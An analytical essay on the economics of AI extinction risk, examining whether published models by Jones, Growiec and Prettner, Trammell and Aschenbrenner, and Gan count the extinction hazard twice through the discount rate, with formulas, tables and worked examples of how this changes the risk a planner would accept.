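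De Zeeuw and Zemel model pollution that raises the chance of doomsday. They find the same extra loss, equal to the added hazard times V, and the result again depends on how steeply the hazard rises. They advise caution with doomsday models, partly because these can lead the planner to prefer doomsday. The model sets the value of the world after doomsday to zero, which is better than V if pollution has made life worse than nothing. A modeller who studies extinction therefore has to assume or argue that V is positive.

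### Risks that come with each step

In other models, the hazard comes from entering untested conditions. In 1996 Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel studied a climate catastrophe that strikes when greenhouse gases pass an unknown threshold. The planner knows that levels up to the past peak are safe, so only exceeding that peak is dangerous.

When crossing an unknown pollution threshold would cause a catastrophe, the yearly risk depends on how fast people pollute. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 100 units of pollution. Adding one unit then carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, whether it takes one year or ten. That is a hazard of 1% a year if the unit is added over one year, but 0.1% a year if it is added over ten. A modeller who puts this risk in the discount rate has therefore already assumed how fast people will pollute.

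This matters for AI because part of the danger may come from training each stronger system. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds on the environmental models and separates this "step hazard" from "state hazard", the danger of having a system of a given capability in use. Slower development leaves the step hazard of reaching a given capability unchanged and adds months of state hazard, so it helps only if researchers use the time to make the systems safer. Gan therefore includes a stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both hazards but takes computing power to build that could otherwise go to customers or capabilities research.

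In Gan's scenario, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, which has a 75% probability if development proceeds at full speed. The scenario's numbers are based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One policy Gan studies starts with safety research, then follows the full-speed development path while using the spare computing power for more safety research. This reduces the risk to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

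Gan does not convert risk and services into one unit, but V allows a rough comparison. Losing 13% of five years' services equals losing 0.65 of an average year's. Suppose, generously, that these services were all human welfare and that the catastrophe would end it. Cutting the risk by 67 percentage points would then be worth that loss if V were more than about one year of welfare. No plausible discount rate makes V that small, so if the scenario is roughly right, the choice of ρ hardly matters to this decision.

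### The paradox of doom

In *The Paradox of Doom*, extinction risk affects prevention by making people more impatient. Growiec and Prettner take their constant chance of dying from Olivier Blanchard's 1985 "perpetual youth" model. This assumption ignores ageing but gives each person a constant discount rate. They discount only for death and extinction.

The table extends the earlier comparison between a selfish person and a planner to other points of view. The formulas come from the paper and use h for extinction, d for individual death and n for births. The percentages are illustrative and again assume that d is 1.25% and that births exactly replace deaths.

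| Point of view | Weight on next year's welfare | Discount rate if h = 0.1% | Discount rate if h = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish individual | (1 − h)(1 − d) | 1.35% | 2.24% |
| Family line, counting every member | (1 − h)(1 − d)(1 + n) | 0.10% | 1.00% |
| Family line, counting its size only in part | (1 − h)[(1 − d)(1 + n)]^θ | 0.10% | 1.00% |
| "Selfish gene" | (1 − h)(1 − d)(1 + n)^α | 0.73% | 1.62% |
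| Society, in the long run | (1 − h)(1 − d)(1 + n) | 0.10% | 1.00% |

The exponent θ runs from 0, for someone who cares only about the family's average welfare, to 1, for someone who cares about its total. θ makes no difference while the family's size is constant. The exponent α reflects the loss of genes in reproduction. When a person dies, all of their genes are lost, but a child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so one birth does not fully make up for one death. α is 0.5 in the table.

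A family can outlast individual deaths because they come at different times and the survivors can have children. Extinction kills everyone at once, so births can't make up for it. Raising the extinction hazard from 0.1% to 1% therefore adds about 0.9 points to the discount rate in every row. News that one's own life will be short affects a selfish person as much as news of extinction would, but it matters less to someone who cares about their descendants.

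The effect comes from not knowing when extinction will happen. Growiec and Prettner show that if people knew the date, it would not affect the discount rate. For example, an annual hazard of 0.1% gives humanity 1,000 more years on average, and welfare 500 years from now gets a weight of 61%. If people knew instead that humanity would end in exactly 1,000 years, welfare in year 500 would get its full weight, and welfare after year 1,000 would get none.

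They draw their paradox from these discount rates: the greater the threat of extinction, the less incentive people have to prevent it. People who come to believe the risk is higher become more impatient and invest less in reducing it, which leaves the risk high. They suggest this may help explain why governments spend so little on preventing pandemics, climate change and AI catastrophes.

The argument has a gap because the hazard acts as a discount rate only if nobody can change it, as the model assumes. Prevention is the one kind of investment that does change the hazard, so its value does not follow from the discount rate alone. The next table tests the conclusion using the formula V = u ÷ (i + h), with impatience i set at 1%. The middle columns show how much V rises if a planner permanently lowers the hazard h by the stated amount.

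| Hazard at the start | Lower it by 0.1 points | Halve it | Remove it | Weight on welfare in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1u | 4.3u | 9.1u | 58% |
| 1% | 2.6u | 16.7u | 50.0u | 37% |
| 5% | 0.3u | 11.9u | 83.3u | 5% |

The last column supports the paradox for investments that do not change the hazard, such as a railway or a pension fund, because their returns are worth much less as the hazard rises. The paradox also holds for small cuts in the hazard. Lowering it by 0.1 percentage points is worth 9.1u if that eliminates the hazard, but only 2.6u if 0.9% remains. However, eliminating the hazard entirely is worth more when the hazard is larger. Halving it becomes more valuable until the hazard reaches about 1.4%, and less valuable after that.

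Growiec and Prettner allow for this by exempting any measure that people believe will lower the risk, since accepting the measure also lowers the hazard that made them impatient. Their examples include funding safety research and pausing the development of dangerous AI capabilities. The exemption is large, because hardly anyone would propose a measure against extinction that they did not expect to work. But it is only partial for measures with small effects, since people who believe that a measure will lower the hazard from 1% to 0.9% would still discount for the remaining 0.9%.

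Delay strengthens the paradox. If a research programme will remove the hazard only after 50 years, humanity must first survive those years at the old hazard. With impatience of 1%, the programme is worth 5.2u today if the hazard is 0.1%, 18.4u if it is 1%, and 4.1u if it is 5%. The programme is worth less at the highest hazard than at the lowest, even though it removes a hazard fifty times as great.

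### High background risk and the value of prevention

The philosopher David Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to impatience. *High risk, low reward* (2023) is addressed to people who believe both that humanity faces a high risk of extinction and that reducing this risk is overwhelmingly important. In its simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value v and the same chance x of extinction, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − x) ÷ x. The future is then worth only four centuries if x is 20%, as some pessimists believe, but 999 centuries if x is 0.1%.

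Suppose someone can lower the risk by a fraction f, but only in this century. The chance of extinction falls by fx, and surviving the century is worth v ÷ x, counting the century itself. The gain is the product of the two, fv, which does not depend on x. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, and removing all of this century's risk is worth one century. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. Lowering this century's risk by 0.1 points is worth 0.5% of a century if x is 20%, but half a century if x is 0.2%.

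Thorstad finds that more generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. Cutting the risk in every future century by 10%, from 20% to 18%, is worth only five-ninths of a century. If the value of each century grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in this century's risk alone is worth 4.5 centuries when the risk per century is 20%, and almost 50,000 when it is 0.2%.

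The cancellation holds only without impatience. If i is above zero, removing one year's hazard is worth h × u ÷ (i + h). With impatience of 1%, that is 0.09u if the hazard is 0.1%, 0.5u if it is 1% and 0.83u if it is 5%. An impatient planner should therefore value removing a year's hazard more when the hazard is higher. Thorstad's upper limit still holds, since the benefit can never exceed one year of welfare.

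The argument is strongest for risks that a project leaves untouched. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad re-examines Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and one of their models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad includes other dangers, for a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because other catastrophes would prevent many of those years of life anyway. If the spending reduces biological risk only this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. For comparison, Thorstad puts the cost of leading global health programmes at about $100 per year of life.

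In a decision about biological risk, the other dangers are exogenous, so they do act like a discount rate. The same is true of the background hazard in a decision about AI. For a planner without impatience who uses the AI hazard of 0.105% a year from Ord's estimates, making AI safe raises V by about 750u if the background hazard is 0.077% a year, but by only 9.5u if it is 1%. A modeller who leaves out the background hazard can therefore greatly overstate the value of AI safety.

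Thorstad suggests that people who want to give the far future less weight could rely on high extinction risk instead of impatience. That argument works only for risks that nobody can reduce. If people can permanently end a risk, a larger risk gives them more reason to do so, as the table above shows.

Most of the replies dispute the assumption that a high risk will last. Thorstad accepts that prevention could be enormously valuable if the risk is high now but soon falls to a very low level, but argues that there is little reason to expect such a fall. In the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, Larks objects that advanced AI is the main reason people do expect it, and that Thorstad deals with AI's role only in a footnote. Wei Dai asks what could pose a 10% risk in every century for ever, since a technologically mature society could build defences against every known danger.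 Another commenter, titotal, defends Thorstad, arguing that even an AI that permanently halved a 20% per-century risk would raise the value of the future only from four centuries to nine. This is correct about halving, but Larks and Wei Dai have much larger reductions in mind.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that the time before extinction could hold immense value even if the risk never falls close to zero. This depends on how fast value grows. In Thorstad's models, a risk of 20% per century leaves too little time for much growth, so the argument works only if the risk is lower or expansion is very rapid.

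Uncertainty about the hazard is a more serious problem for Thorstad, whose calculations treat the hazard as known. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that someone who finds Stern's 0.1% and Ng's 0.01% equally credible should use a rate much closer to Ng's. Without impatience, V is 1,000u at Stern's rate and 10,000u at Ng's, and the average of 5,500u corresponds to a constant hazard of 0.018%.

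The same essay gives, as a subjective judgement, a 5% to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. In Thorstad's pessimistic case, a risk of 20% per century is a hazard of 0.22% a year, which makes V about 450u. Even a 5% chance that the hazard is really 0.01% a year raises V to about 930u, and more than half of that comes from the unlikely safe future.

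## Whether published AI models count the hazard twice

Economists who model AI and extinction seldom say how much AI hazard their discount rate already contains. A reader has to infer k from how the authors define ρ and where they got its value, and these can imply different answers. A modeller may define ρ as pure impatience but borrow a value that someone else chose with extinction in mind. Or a modeller may define ρ loosely but take its value from old data on saving, which can reflect hardly any fear of AI.

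Two of the five models below compare a world with advanced AI to one without it, and discount both at the same ρ. This is right if ρ = i + b, because people are impatient and exposed to other dangers in either world. If ρ also contains k, the model counts that much AI hazard twice in the world with AI and once in the world without AI, where it does not belong. Subtracting k from the shared rate corrects both worlds.

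### A gamble on faster growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) studies how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. The final version came out in *American Economic Review: Insights* in December 2024, so later work usually cites it as Jones (2024).

In the simpler of its two models, people run an advanced AI for T years. Consumption grows at a rate g all that time, and the chance of surviving to the end is exp(−aT). To keep the algebra short, Jones lets the growth and the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount for ever. With N people and consumption of c₀ at the start, expected welfare is

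exp(−aT) × N × u(c₀ exp(gT)) ÷ ρ

Because ρ divides the whole expression, it does not affect the best T. One more year of AI raises consumption forever after and puts that same endless future at risk, so discounting shrinks the gain and the loss in equal proportion. The planner stops when a year of life is worth g ÷ a years of consumption, and this condition does not contain ρ. The answer would therefore be the same whether ρ covered only hazards from sources other than AI, which would leave no overlap, or consisted entirely of AI hazard.

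The discount rate starts to matter once people have to wait for the growth. In the second model, consumption rises year by year, people are born at a rate n and die at a rate d, and the planner adds up everybody's welfare:

V = ∫₀^∞ exp(−ρt) × N₀ exp((n − d)t) × u(c₀ exp(gt)) dt

Births (n) and deaths (d), which Jones writes as b and m, change the number of people whose welfare counts, so the effective discount rate is R = ρ − n + d. AI raises g and may lower d, but with probability q it kills everyone at the outset. The planner adopts AI if (1 − q) times V with AI exceeds V without it.

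In the calibration, Jones sets the difference ρ − n at 1% and calls it an effective rate of time preference, but gives no value for ρ itself. With d at 1%, R is 2%. ρ would be 2% if births just replaced deaths, and 3% if the birth rate were 2%. Jones gives no source or reason for setting ρ − n at 1%. The Green Book's catastrophe term is also 1%, but nothing in the paper links the two figures.

The death rate is unlikely to include the overlap. A d of 1% corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years, and statisticians calculate life expectancy from records of deaths, which include no extinctions. Any k would therefore have to be in the 1% for time preference. It is zero if Jones meant that figure as impatience, but may be positive if the figure comes from a rate that allowed for extinction. The text doesn't establish whether the model double counts the risk.

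Any double counting would cause only a modest error. If 0.1 of the 2 percentage points in R were AI hazard, the correct R would be 1.9%. A steady flow of welfare would then be worth 52.6 years of that flow instead of 50, so the model would understate V by 5%. It would also understate the value of the world without AI, which reduces the effect on the decision to adopt.

A different problem arises if AI stays dangerous after people adopt it. The model has no separate term for a continuing AI hazard, and adding the hazard to ρ would also apply it to the world without AI. It would be better to add it to the death rate in the AI world. Jones already lets that rate differ from the ordinary one, to see what happens if AI halves mortality, and points out that the chance of surviving depends only on the sum of extinction risk and ordinary mortality.

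The calibration leaves out the background hazard. At an R of 2% this makes little difference, but Jones also tries a version for planners who care more about the distant future, with ρ − n at −0.45%. If AI halves the death rate to 0.5%, R in the AI world is only 0.05%. Suppose AI also lifts welfare to its upper limit at once. V is then 2,000 years of that welfare, which is why Jones finds that a planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 90%. Adding the 0.077% annual risk that remains in Ord's estimates when AI is excluded cuts the 2,000 years to 787. Leaving out this hazard overstates the value of the future, whereas double counting understates it, and the error is many times larger than the 5% error in the last example.

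### Spending on safety when only the living count

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of advanced AI for granted and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. A representative person chooses safety spending x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − q(x)) × β × V

Here c is the income left for consumption, and q(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as x rises. V is the person's welfare from the next period on, and β is the weight on that welfare. A period lasts ten years in the baseline. At the end of the first period, AI either kills everyone or stops being a danger.

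Jones again gives no source for the yearly discount factor of 0.99, which corresponds to a rate of 1.005% a year and makes β 0.904 for a decade. However, he is more explicit than in the earlier paper about what the rate includes. He writes that existential risks other than AI could enter through β, and expects them to matter little because they are small. AI risk has its own term, q(x), so this division avoids double counting.

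Ord's estimates support the remark about size. A background hazard of 0.077% a year adds up to 0.77% over a decade, which is not far below the 1% that Jones assumes for AI. Yet including it would only lower β from 0.904 to 0.897. Nobody in the model can reduce the background hazard, and it only slightly lowers the value of the future, whereas people can spend money to reduce the similar-sized risk from AI.

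An overlap could distort this model's results only slightly, because the discount rate covers one decade. Jones takes V from the value that US agencies place on preventing a death, about $10 million or roughly 180 times yearly consumption per person, rather than calculating it as u ÷ R. He then scales it down, because a 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger arrives. Even if the entire 1% a year were AI hazard that q(x) also contains, removing it would raise β × V by only 11%.

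Because of the same shortcut, the $10 million might reflect some fear of extinction. Such figures are based on how much people will pay to avoid small risks of death, and people who expect an early end for everyone have fewer years to protect. If they had believed in an AI hazard of 0.1% a year, they would have expected about 2% less from their next 40 years, ignoring other discounting. The true reduction is probably smaller, because few people held such beliefs when economists gathered most of the evidence.

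In the baseline, Jones gives no weight to people not yet born, and the best level of spending is still 15.8% of GDP. One variation adds a future generation as large as the present one and values each of its lives at twice the remaining years of today's average American. This triples the value at stake and raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP. Jones also assumes the size of this addition, without using a discount rate.

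Jones tests the conclusion on ten million random combinations of parameters but keeps the yearly factor at 0.99, so the weight β varies only with the length of the period, from 0.95 for five years to 0.82 for twenty. Testing other yearly factors would have been easy, though over such short periods it would not have changed the results much.

### A discount rate that leaves out man-made danger

The most careful definition of ρ comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They want to know whether faster technological progress makes a catastrophe more likely in the long run, and their planner maximises

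V = ∫₀^∞ exp(−ρt) × S(t) × u(C(t)) dt

The survival probability S(t) covers only catastrophes that people cause. The paper describes the discount rate ρ as "pure time preference and/or some rate of natural and unavoidable existential risk". The "and/or" leaves open how much of ρ is impatience, but ρ includes no risk that people create, so k is zero by definition. This division matches the distinction between exogenous and endogenous hazards.

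The man-made hazard depends on technology and on policy. If A is the level of technology and x the share of potential output that people consume instead of giving it up for safety, the simulated hazard is

hazard = constant × A × x²

Doubling A doubles the hazard, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that keeps its consumption fixed as technology improves, and spends all the extra output on safety, therefore becomes steadily safer. The planner in the simulation does not do this at first, because people are still fairly poor, V is low, and giving up consumption would reduce welfare more than the added safety would raise it. The hazard therefore rises with technology for about a century before safety spending begins to bring it down.

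For the simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set ρ at 2%, which they describe as a central estimate from macroeconomics. They cite an estimate that natural risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year, so nearly all of the 2% has to be impatience. Impatience may even exceed 2%. They explain that if the population grows at a rate n and the planner adds up everyone's welfare, impatience and natural risk together equal ρ + n.

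A discount rate defined as pure impatience can still include extinction risk if its value comes from elsewhere. Macroeconomists infer impatience largely from saving and interest rates, and until recently savers hardly feared AI. But the explicit hazard in this model includes every human-made catastrophe, and the simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Estimates that draw on Cold War data may include some fear of such a war, which S(t) also accounts for.

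Suppose that fear of man-made catastrophe accounted for 0.1 of the 2 percentage points. V would then be about 5% too low, and the planner would start making sacrifices for safety later than is best. In the simulation, the planner starts around year 100, or 2049. Until then, the welfare loss from reducing the hazard by a given amount falls by about 3% a year, so a 5% error in V would delay the start by less than two years.

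Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the constant in the hazard so that today's man-made risk is about 0.1% a year, and they cite Stern for the figure. This number looks the most like double counting, because Stern used it as a discount rate. They would have counted it twice if they had also kept it in ρ, but their ρ comes from a different source. In effect, they moved Stern's hazard from the discount rate to the survival probability, which a planner can influence.

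However, Stern's examples did not include AI, so a man-made hazard that matches his total may not count AI at all, even though the paper's introduction mentions calls to pause AI development. Ord's estimates imply a man-made hazard of about 0.18% a year today, which the simulated hazard reaches only at its peak around 2049. The paper presents the simulation as an illustration, and its general results do not depend on the 0.1%.

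In the December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. The abstract neither defines ρ nor gives its value, so the verdict here applies to the 2024 draft.

### Fear of extinction inside the discount rate

The clearest overlap is in *The Economics of p(doom)* by Growiec and Prettner (2026). Their planner also maximises ∫ exp(−ρt) S(t) u(C(t)) dt, with time running from the moment when AI takes over the world's main decisions. In a footnote, they write that ρ may reflect short-sightedness, limited rationality, "the fear of individual death or human extinction", and a preference for equity between generations. The survival probability S(t) already accounts for extinction, so the same danger can lower the weight of the future through both factors.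 The footnote does not specify how much of ρ, if any, reflects extinction risk.

AI risk enters S(t) in several ways. The authors split the probability of doom into four steps: transformative AI arrives (p₁), it takes over (p₂), its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), or its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them when they later go wrong (p₄). This gives

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

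If each of the four probabilities is 50%, p(doom) is 19%. The welfare comparisons begin at the takeover, so they use only p₃, the probability of immediate extinction, and p₄, the probability of extinction some decades later. In other scenarios, extinction is certain at a known date, or its hazard rises as consumption grows.

Growiec and Prettner's advice about other dangers is inconsistent with the footnote. To allow for the background hazard b from asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, they would replace ρ with ρ + b, which is correct only if ρ does not already include those dangers. Anyone who follows both the footnote and this advice counts the background hazard twice as well. Growiec and Prettner correctly require that AI leave b unchanged, and note that it might not, because AI could lower b by designing vaccines or raise it by designing pathogens.

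The footnote belongs to a passage about a somewhat different worry, that a society may give extinction more weight than its true probability warrants. Growiec and Prettner answer that any systematic extra weight would add to ρ, and that they try values of 0.2%, 1%, 3% and 5% for ρ anyway. They treat 3% as the central case and call it reasonable, without citing a source. They mean it to be net of population growth, so if the population grows by 1% a year, the rate before that deduction is 4%.

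Varying ρ answers the charge of double counting better than one might expect. If the overlap is a constant k, it raises the discount rate by k both with and without AI, so the model gives the correct answer at ρ − k. Readers who know k can find that answer among the results for lower rates, and those who don't can at least see how much the answer depends on the rate.

At a rate of 3%, little is. With curvature of 1.5 and growth of 30% a year under AI, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would accept certain extinction if it came no sooner than 196 years after the takeover. If 0.1 of the 3 points were a duplicate, the correct rate would be 2.9%, and the same formula would give 203 years. The largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction would stay at 0.28%. (In one passage they write 0.0028%, but their table and their discussion both have 0.28%.)

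The same overlap is serious at low rates. A planner whose true rate is 0.2% would insist on 3,567 years. Counting 0.1 percentage points of hazard twice raises the rate to 0.3% and reduces the requirement to 2,275 years. These recomputed figures use a starting consumption of about 47,000, which the published tables imply. This value also helps explain why the planner tolerates so little immediate risk at any ρ, because with curvature of 1.5 it makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones assumes six.

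The defence does not answer the worry that prompted it. A society that dreads extinction more than the probabilities warrant should demand that it be less likely, or at least further off. Adding the dread to ρ mostly has the opposite effect. Raising ρ from 1% to 3% brings the earliest acceptable date of extinction forward from 613 years to 196, and raises the acceptable chance of immediate extinction from 0.22% to 0.28%. With curvature of 1, the acceptable immediate risk does fall as ρ rises, but only because a higher ρ also discounts the future benefits of growth, which have no upper limit in that case.

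The mistake is to treat aversion to extinction as a belief that extinction is likely. A higher discount rate gives later welfare less weight, which is reasonable if an unavoidable end is more likely. But it also makes the loss from extinction look smaller, whereas someone who thinks extinction would be worse has reason to give more weight to preventing it.

A grid of constant rates also cannot remove an overlap that changes over time. In one scenario the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. If the factor is 0.001 and consumption grows by 30% a year, the hazard rises from 1.1% to 2.6% a year over 50 years. People who foresaw this would not discount at a constant rate, so no single value of ρ − k would be right. The scenario with a known date also poses a problem, because humanity is certain to survive until then, and a ρ that includes fear of extinction discounts those years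 for a danger that the scenario rules out.

Trying several discount rates does protect the paper's main conclusion, that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Growiec and Prettner consider a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance after 50 years. With curvature of 1, the planner would give up at least 12% of consumption every year to remove both risks, at every discount rate and growth rate they try. Present spending is a tiny fraction of that, so no plausible k would reverse the conclusion. The exact amounts are less reliable, especially for later dangers. To avoid certain extinction after 100 years, with growth of 30%, the planner would give up 92% of consumption at a ρ of 3% but 27% at a ρ of 5%.

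### Keeping risk and benefit apart

A model can count the hazard twice in its discount rate only if it places a value on the future that a catastrophe would destroy. Gan doesn't do this, and reports the risk and the lost services separately. The ρ in the scenario is a measure of how much AI research speeds up as the models improve, not a discount rate. Anyone who uses Gan's results to decide how much to spend on safety needs a discount rate, and has to know whether that rate already includes extinction risk.

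Jones also cites a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which delaying a transformative technology can be best if some of its harms are irreversible. We cannot tell from that finding what their discount rate covers, or therefore whether the model counts the hazard twice.

In the table, "clean" means that the authors' own account of ρ keeps the modelled hazard out of it.

| Model | Discount rate on welfare | Source given for the rate | How extinction risk enters | Verdict |
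|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* (second model) | 1% net of births, plus a death rate of 1% | None | One-time probability at adoption | Ambiguous |
| Jones, on safety spending | About 1% a year | None | One-time probability that spending reduces | Clean, though the value is unexplained |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024 draft | 2% | Macroeconomic estimates | Man-made hazard that depends on technology and policy | Clean in definition; the value may contain some fear of nuclear war |
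| Growiec and Prettner | 0.2% to 5%, with 3% as the central case | None for the 3% | Immediate, delayed or rising risk after an AI takeover | Overlapping in definition, by an unknown amount |
| Gan | None needed to compare risk with services | Not applicable | Monthly hazard during development | Clean, because risk and benefit stay separate |

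## How the overlap changes the risk a planner accepts

Double counting extinction risk makes a planner undervalue both the future that a catastrophe would destroy and the future benefits of AI. Whether the planner then accepts too much or too little risk depends on which value falls by the larger proportion. In the simplest case, both fall by the same proportion, and the acceptable risk does not change.

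### A case where the discount rate cancels

In the simple model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, ρ does not affect how many years, T, people should run AI. The logarithm of expected welfare shows why:

ln(expected welfare) = −aT + ln u(c) + ln N − ln ρ

Here a is the AI hazard, N is the number of people, and c is consumption after T years of growth at a rate g_AI. One more year of AI lowers the first term by a and raises the second by g_AI ÷ v(c), where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The discount rate appears only in the last term, which does not depend on T. The planner therefore stops when

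v(c) = g_AI ÷ a

Jones starts v at 6, because a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. If AI brings growth of 10% and a hazard of 1% a year, the planner runs it until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on curvature:

| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
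| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the hazard is 2% instead, the planner never turns AI on, because g_AI ÷ a is 5 and a year of life is already worth more than 5.

These answers hold at any discount rate, but the cancellation depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), which summarizes and extends Jones's paper, has the risk arrive gradually and the economy grow by 2% a year whenever AI is off. With curvature just above 1, AI growth of 10% and a hazard of 1%, these changes shorten the optimal time to run AI from 37 years to 15.

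It also brings the discount rate back. If curvature is exactly 1 and g is ordinary growth without AI, the planner in such a model stops when

v(c) = (g_AI − g) ÷ a − g ÷ ρ

Extinction now destroys a future that would have improved anyway, and a patient planner gives those later improvements more weight. With the same growth rates and hazard, a planner with a ρ of 2% runs AI for 10 years, one with 1.1% runs it for 1.8 years, and one with 1% never starts. So if the true rate is 1% and the modeller raises it to 1.1% by double counting extinction risk, the planner accepts a 1.8% chance of extinction that the correct calculation would have ruled out.

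### When AI only makes people richer

In Jones's second model, where the risk comes once, at the outset, the risk cutoff q* is the probability at which adopting AI and refusing it are equally good:

(1 − q*) × V with AI = V without AI

The formula for q* is simplest if AI brings a "singularity", which in this model means unlimited consumption straight away. Let today's consumption be 1. With curvature above 1, Jones gives yearly welfare an upper limit ū:

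u(c) = ū − c^(1 − γ) ÷ (γ − 1)

At today's consumption this equals v, so ū = v + 1 ÷ (γ − 1). A singularity lifts welfare to ū at once and keeps it there, while without AI consumption grows at g and welfare approaches ū slowly. Discounting both at the effective rate R gives

V with AI = ū ÷ R

V without AI = ū ÷ R − [1 ÷ (γ − 1)] × 1 ÷ (R + (γ − 1)g)

Substituting these into the definition of q* gives Jones's cutoff:

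q* = 1 ÷ (1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1 ÷ (1 + (γ − 1)g ÷ R)

The first factor is the share of the upper limit on welfare that people lack today. With γ at 2 and v at 6, welfare is 6 out of a maximum of 7, so even unlimited wealth could add only a seventh of the maximum. The second factor accounts for ordinary growth, which would eventually close most of that gap anyway. With g and R both at 2%, the second factor is one half. Multiplying the two gives 7.1%, the highest risk the planner would accept for unlimited consumption.

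A higher R raises this cutoff, because the planner cares less that ordinary growth would have brought much of the gain anyway. An overlap therefore makes the planner too willing to take the risk. If R is 2% and 0.1 percentage points of it are a duplicate, the correct cutoff is 7.0%, so the mistake hardly matters. But if R is 0.2% and half of it is a duplicate, the cutoff should be 0.7% instead of 1.3%.

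A 1% proportional error in R changes q* by (γ − 1)g ÷ (R + (γ − 1)g) per cent. If (γ − 1)g is 2%, that change is 0.5% when R is 2% and 0.91% when R is 0.2%. At low rates, the proportional error in q* is therefore almost as large as the one in R.

The next table compares a singularity with growth of 10% a year. The illustrative figures use Jones's welfare function, a v of 6 and ordinary growth of 2%. In each pair of columns, the second discount rate is the first minus the 0.1-point overlap.

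| What AI brings | R = 2% | R = 1.9% | R = 0.2% | R = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity, γ = 2 | 7.1% | 7.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 10% growth, γ = 1 | 36.4% | 37.4% | 71.4% | 75.5% |

In the last row, the overlap has the opposite effect. With curvature of 1, welfare has no upper limit, so the welfare gain from AI keeps growing. Most of that gain comes in the distant future, and a planner who discounts too much underestimates it even more than the loss from extinction. The acceptable risk should therefore be higher than the double-counted figure.

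The errors at an R of 2% are small because the overlap also discounts the world without AI. In the singularity case with γ at 2, the 0.1-point overlap lowers V by 5.0% in the world with AI and by 5.2% in the world without it. These errors nearly cancel because q* depends only on the ratio of the two values. The correct cutoff is 7.0%, and leaving the overlap in both worlds gives 7.1%, but removing it from the AI world alone would give 11.8%.

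If the extra 0.1 percentage points instead represent a danger that continues after adoption, they belong only in the AI world's rate. With rates of 2% in that world and 1.9% in the other, the planner should accept a one-time risk of at most 2.1%. A modeller who applies 2% to both worlds would accept more than three times that risk.

### When AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's model, if AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, the discount rate R falls to 1.5% in the world with AI and stays at 2% in the world without it. If AI also brings a singularity and γ is 2, the lower death rate raises the highest extinction risk the planner accepts from 7.1% to 30.4%.

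Now removing the overlap raises the acceptable risk. With 0.1 points taken out of both rates, the cutoff goes from 30.4% to 31.4%. To see why, write R_AI for the effective rate with AI and q_c for the cutoff that the gain in consumption would justify alone:

q* = 1 − (R_AI ÷ R) × (1 − q_c)

Lower mortality cuts the discount rate by half a percentage point, which is a larger share of a smaller rate. The ratio R_AI ÷ R is 0.75 with the overlap (1.5 ÷ 2) and 0.737 without it (1.4 ÷ 1.9), so longer lives alone would justify a risk of 25% with the overlap and 26.3% without it. The gain from consumption shrinks slightly, as before, but the gain from longer lives outweighs this reduction.

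The reversal is much more striking in Jones's own test of lower discounting, which has nothing to do with double counting. He lowers time preference net of births from 1% to −0.45% and reports these cutoffs for a singularity:

| Curvature (γ) | Mortality unchanged, 1% | Mortality unchanged, −0.45% | Mortality halved, 1% | Mortality halved, −0.45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
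| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

When a planner with γ at 2 discounts the future less, the risk they accept for wealth alone falls by more than half, but the risk they accept for wealth and longer lives triples. In the lower-discounting case with halved mortality, R is 0.05% with AI and 0.55% without it. A steady level of welfare is therefore worth eleven times as much in the AI world, and a planner would accept a 10-in-11 chance of losing everything to reach it.

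An effective rate of 0.05% is so low that an overlap of 0.05 percentage points would account for all of it, and removing that overlap would give the AI world an infinite value. Adding the missing background hazard of 0.077% a year to both rates has the opposite effect and lowers the risk the planner accepts from 91.2% to 80%.

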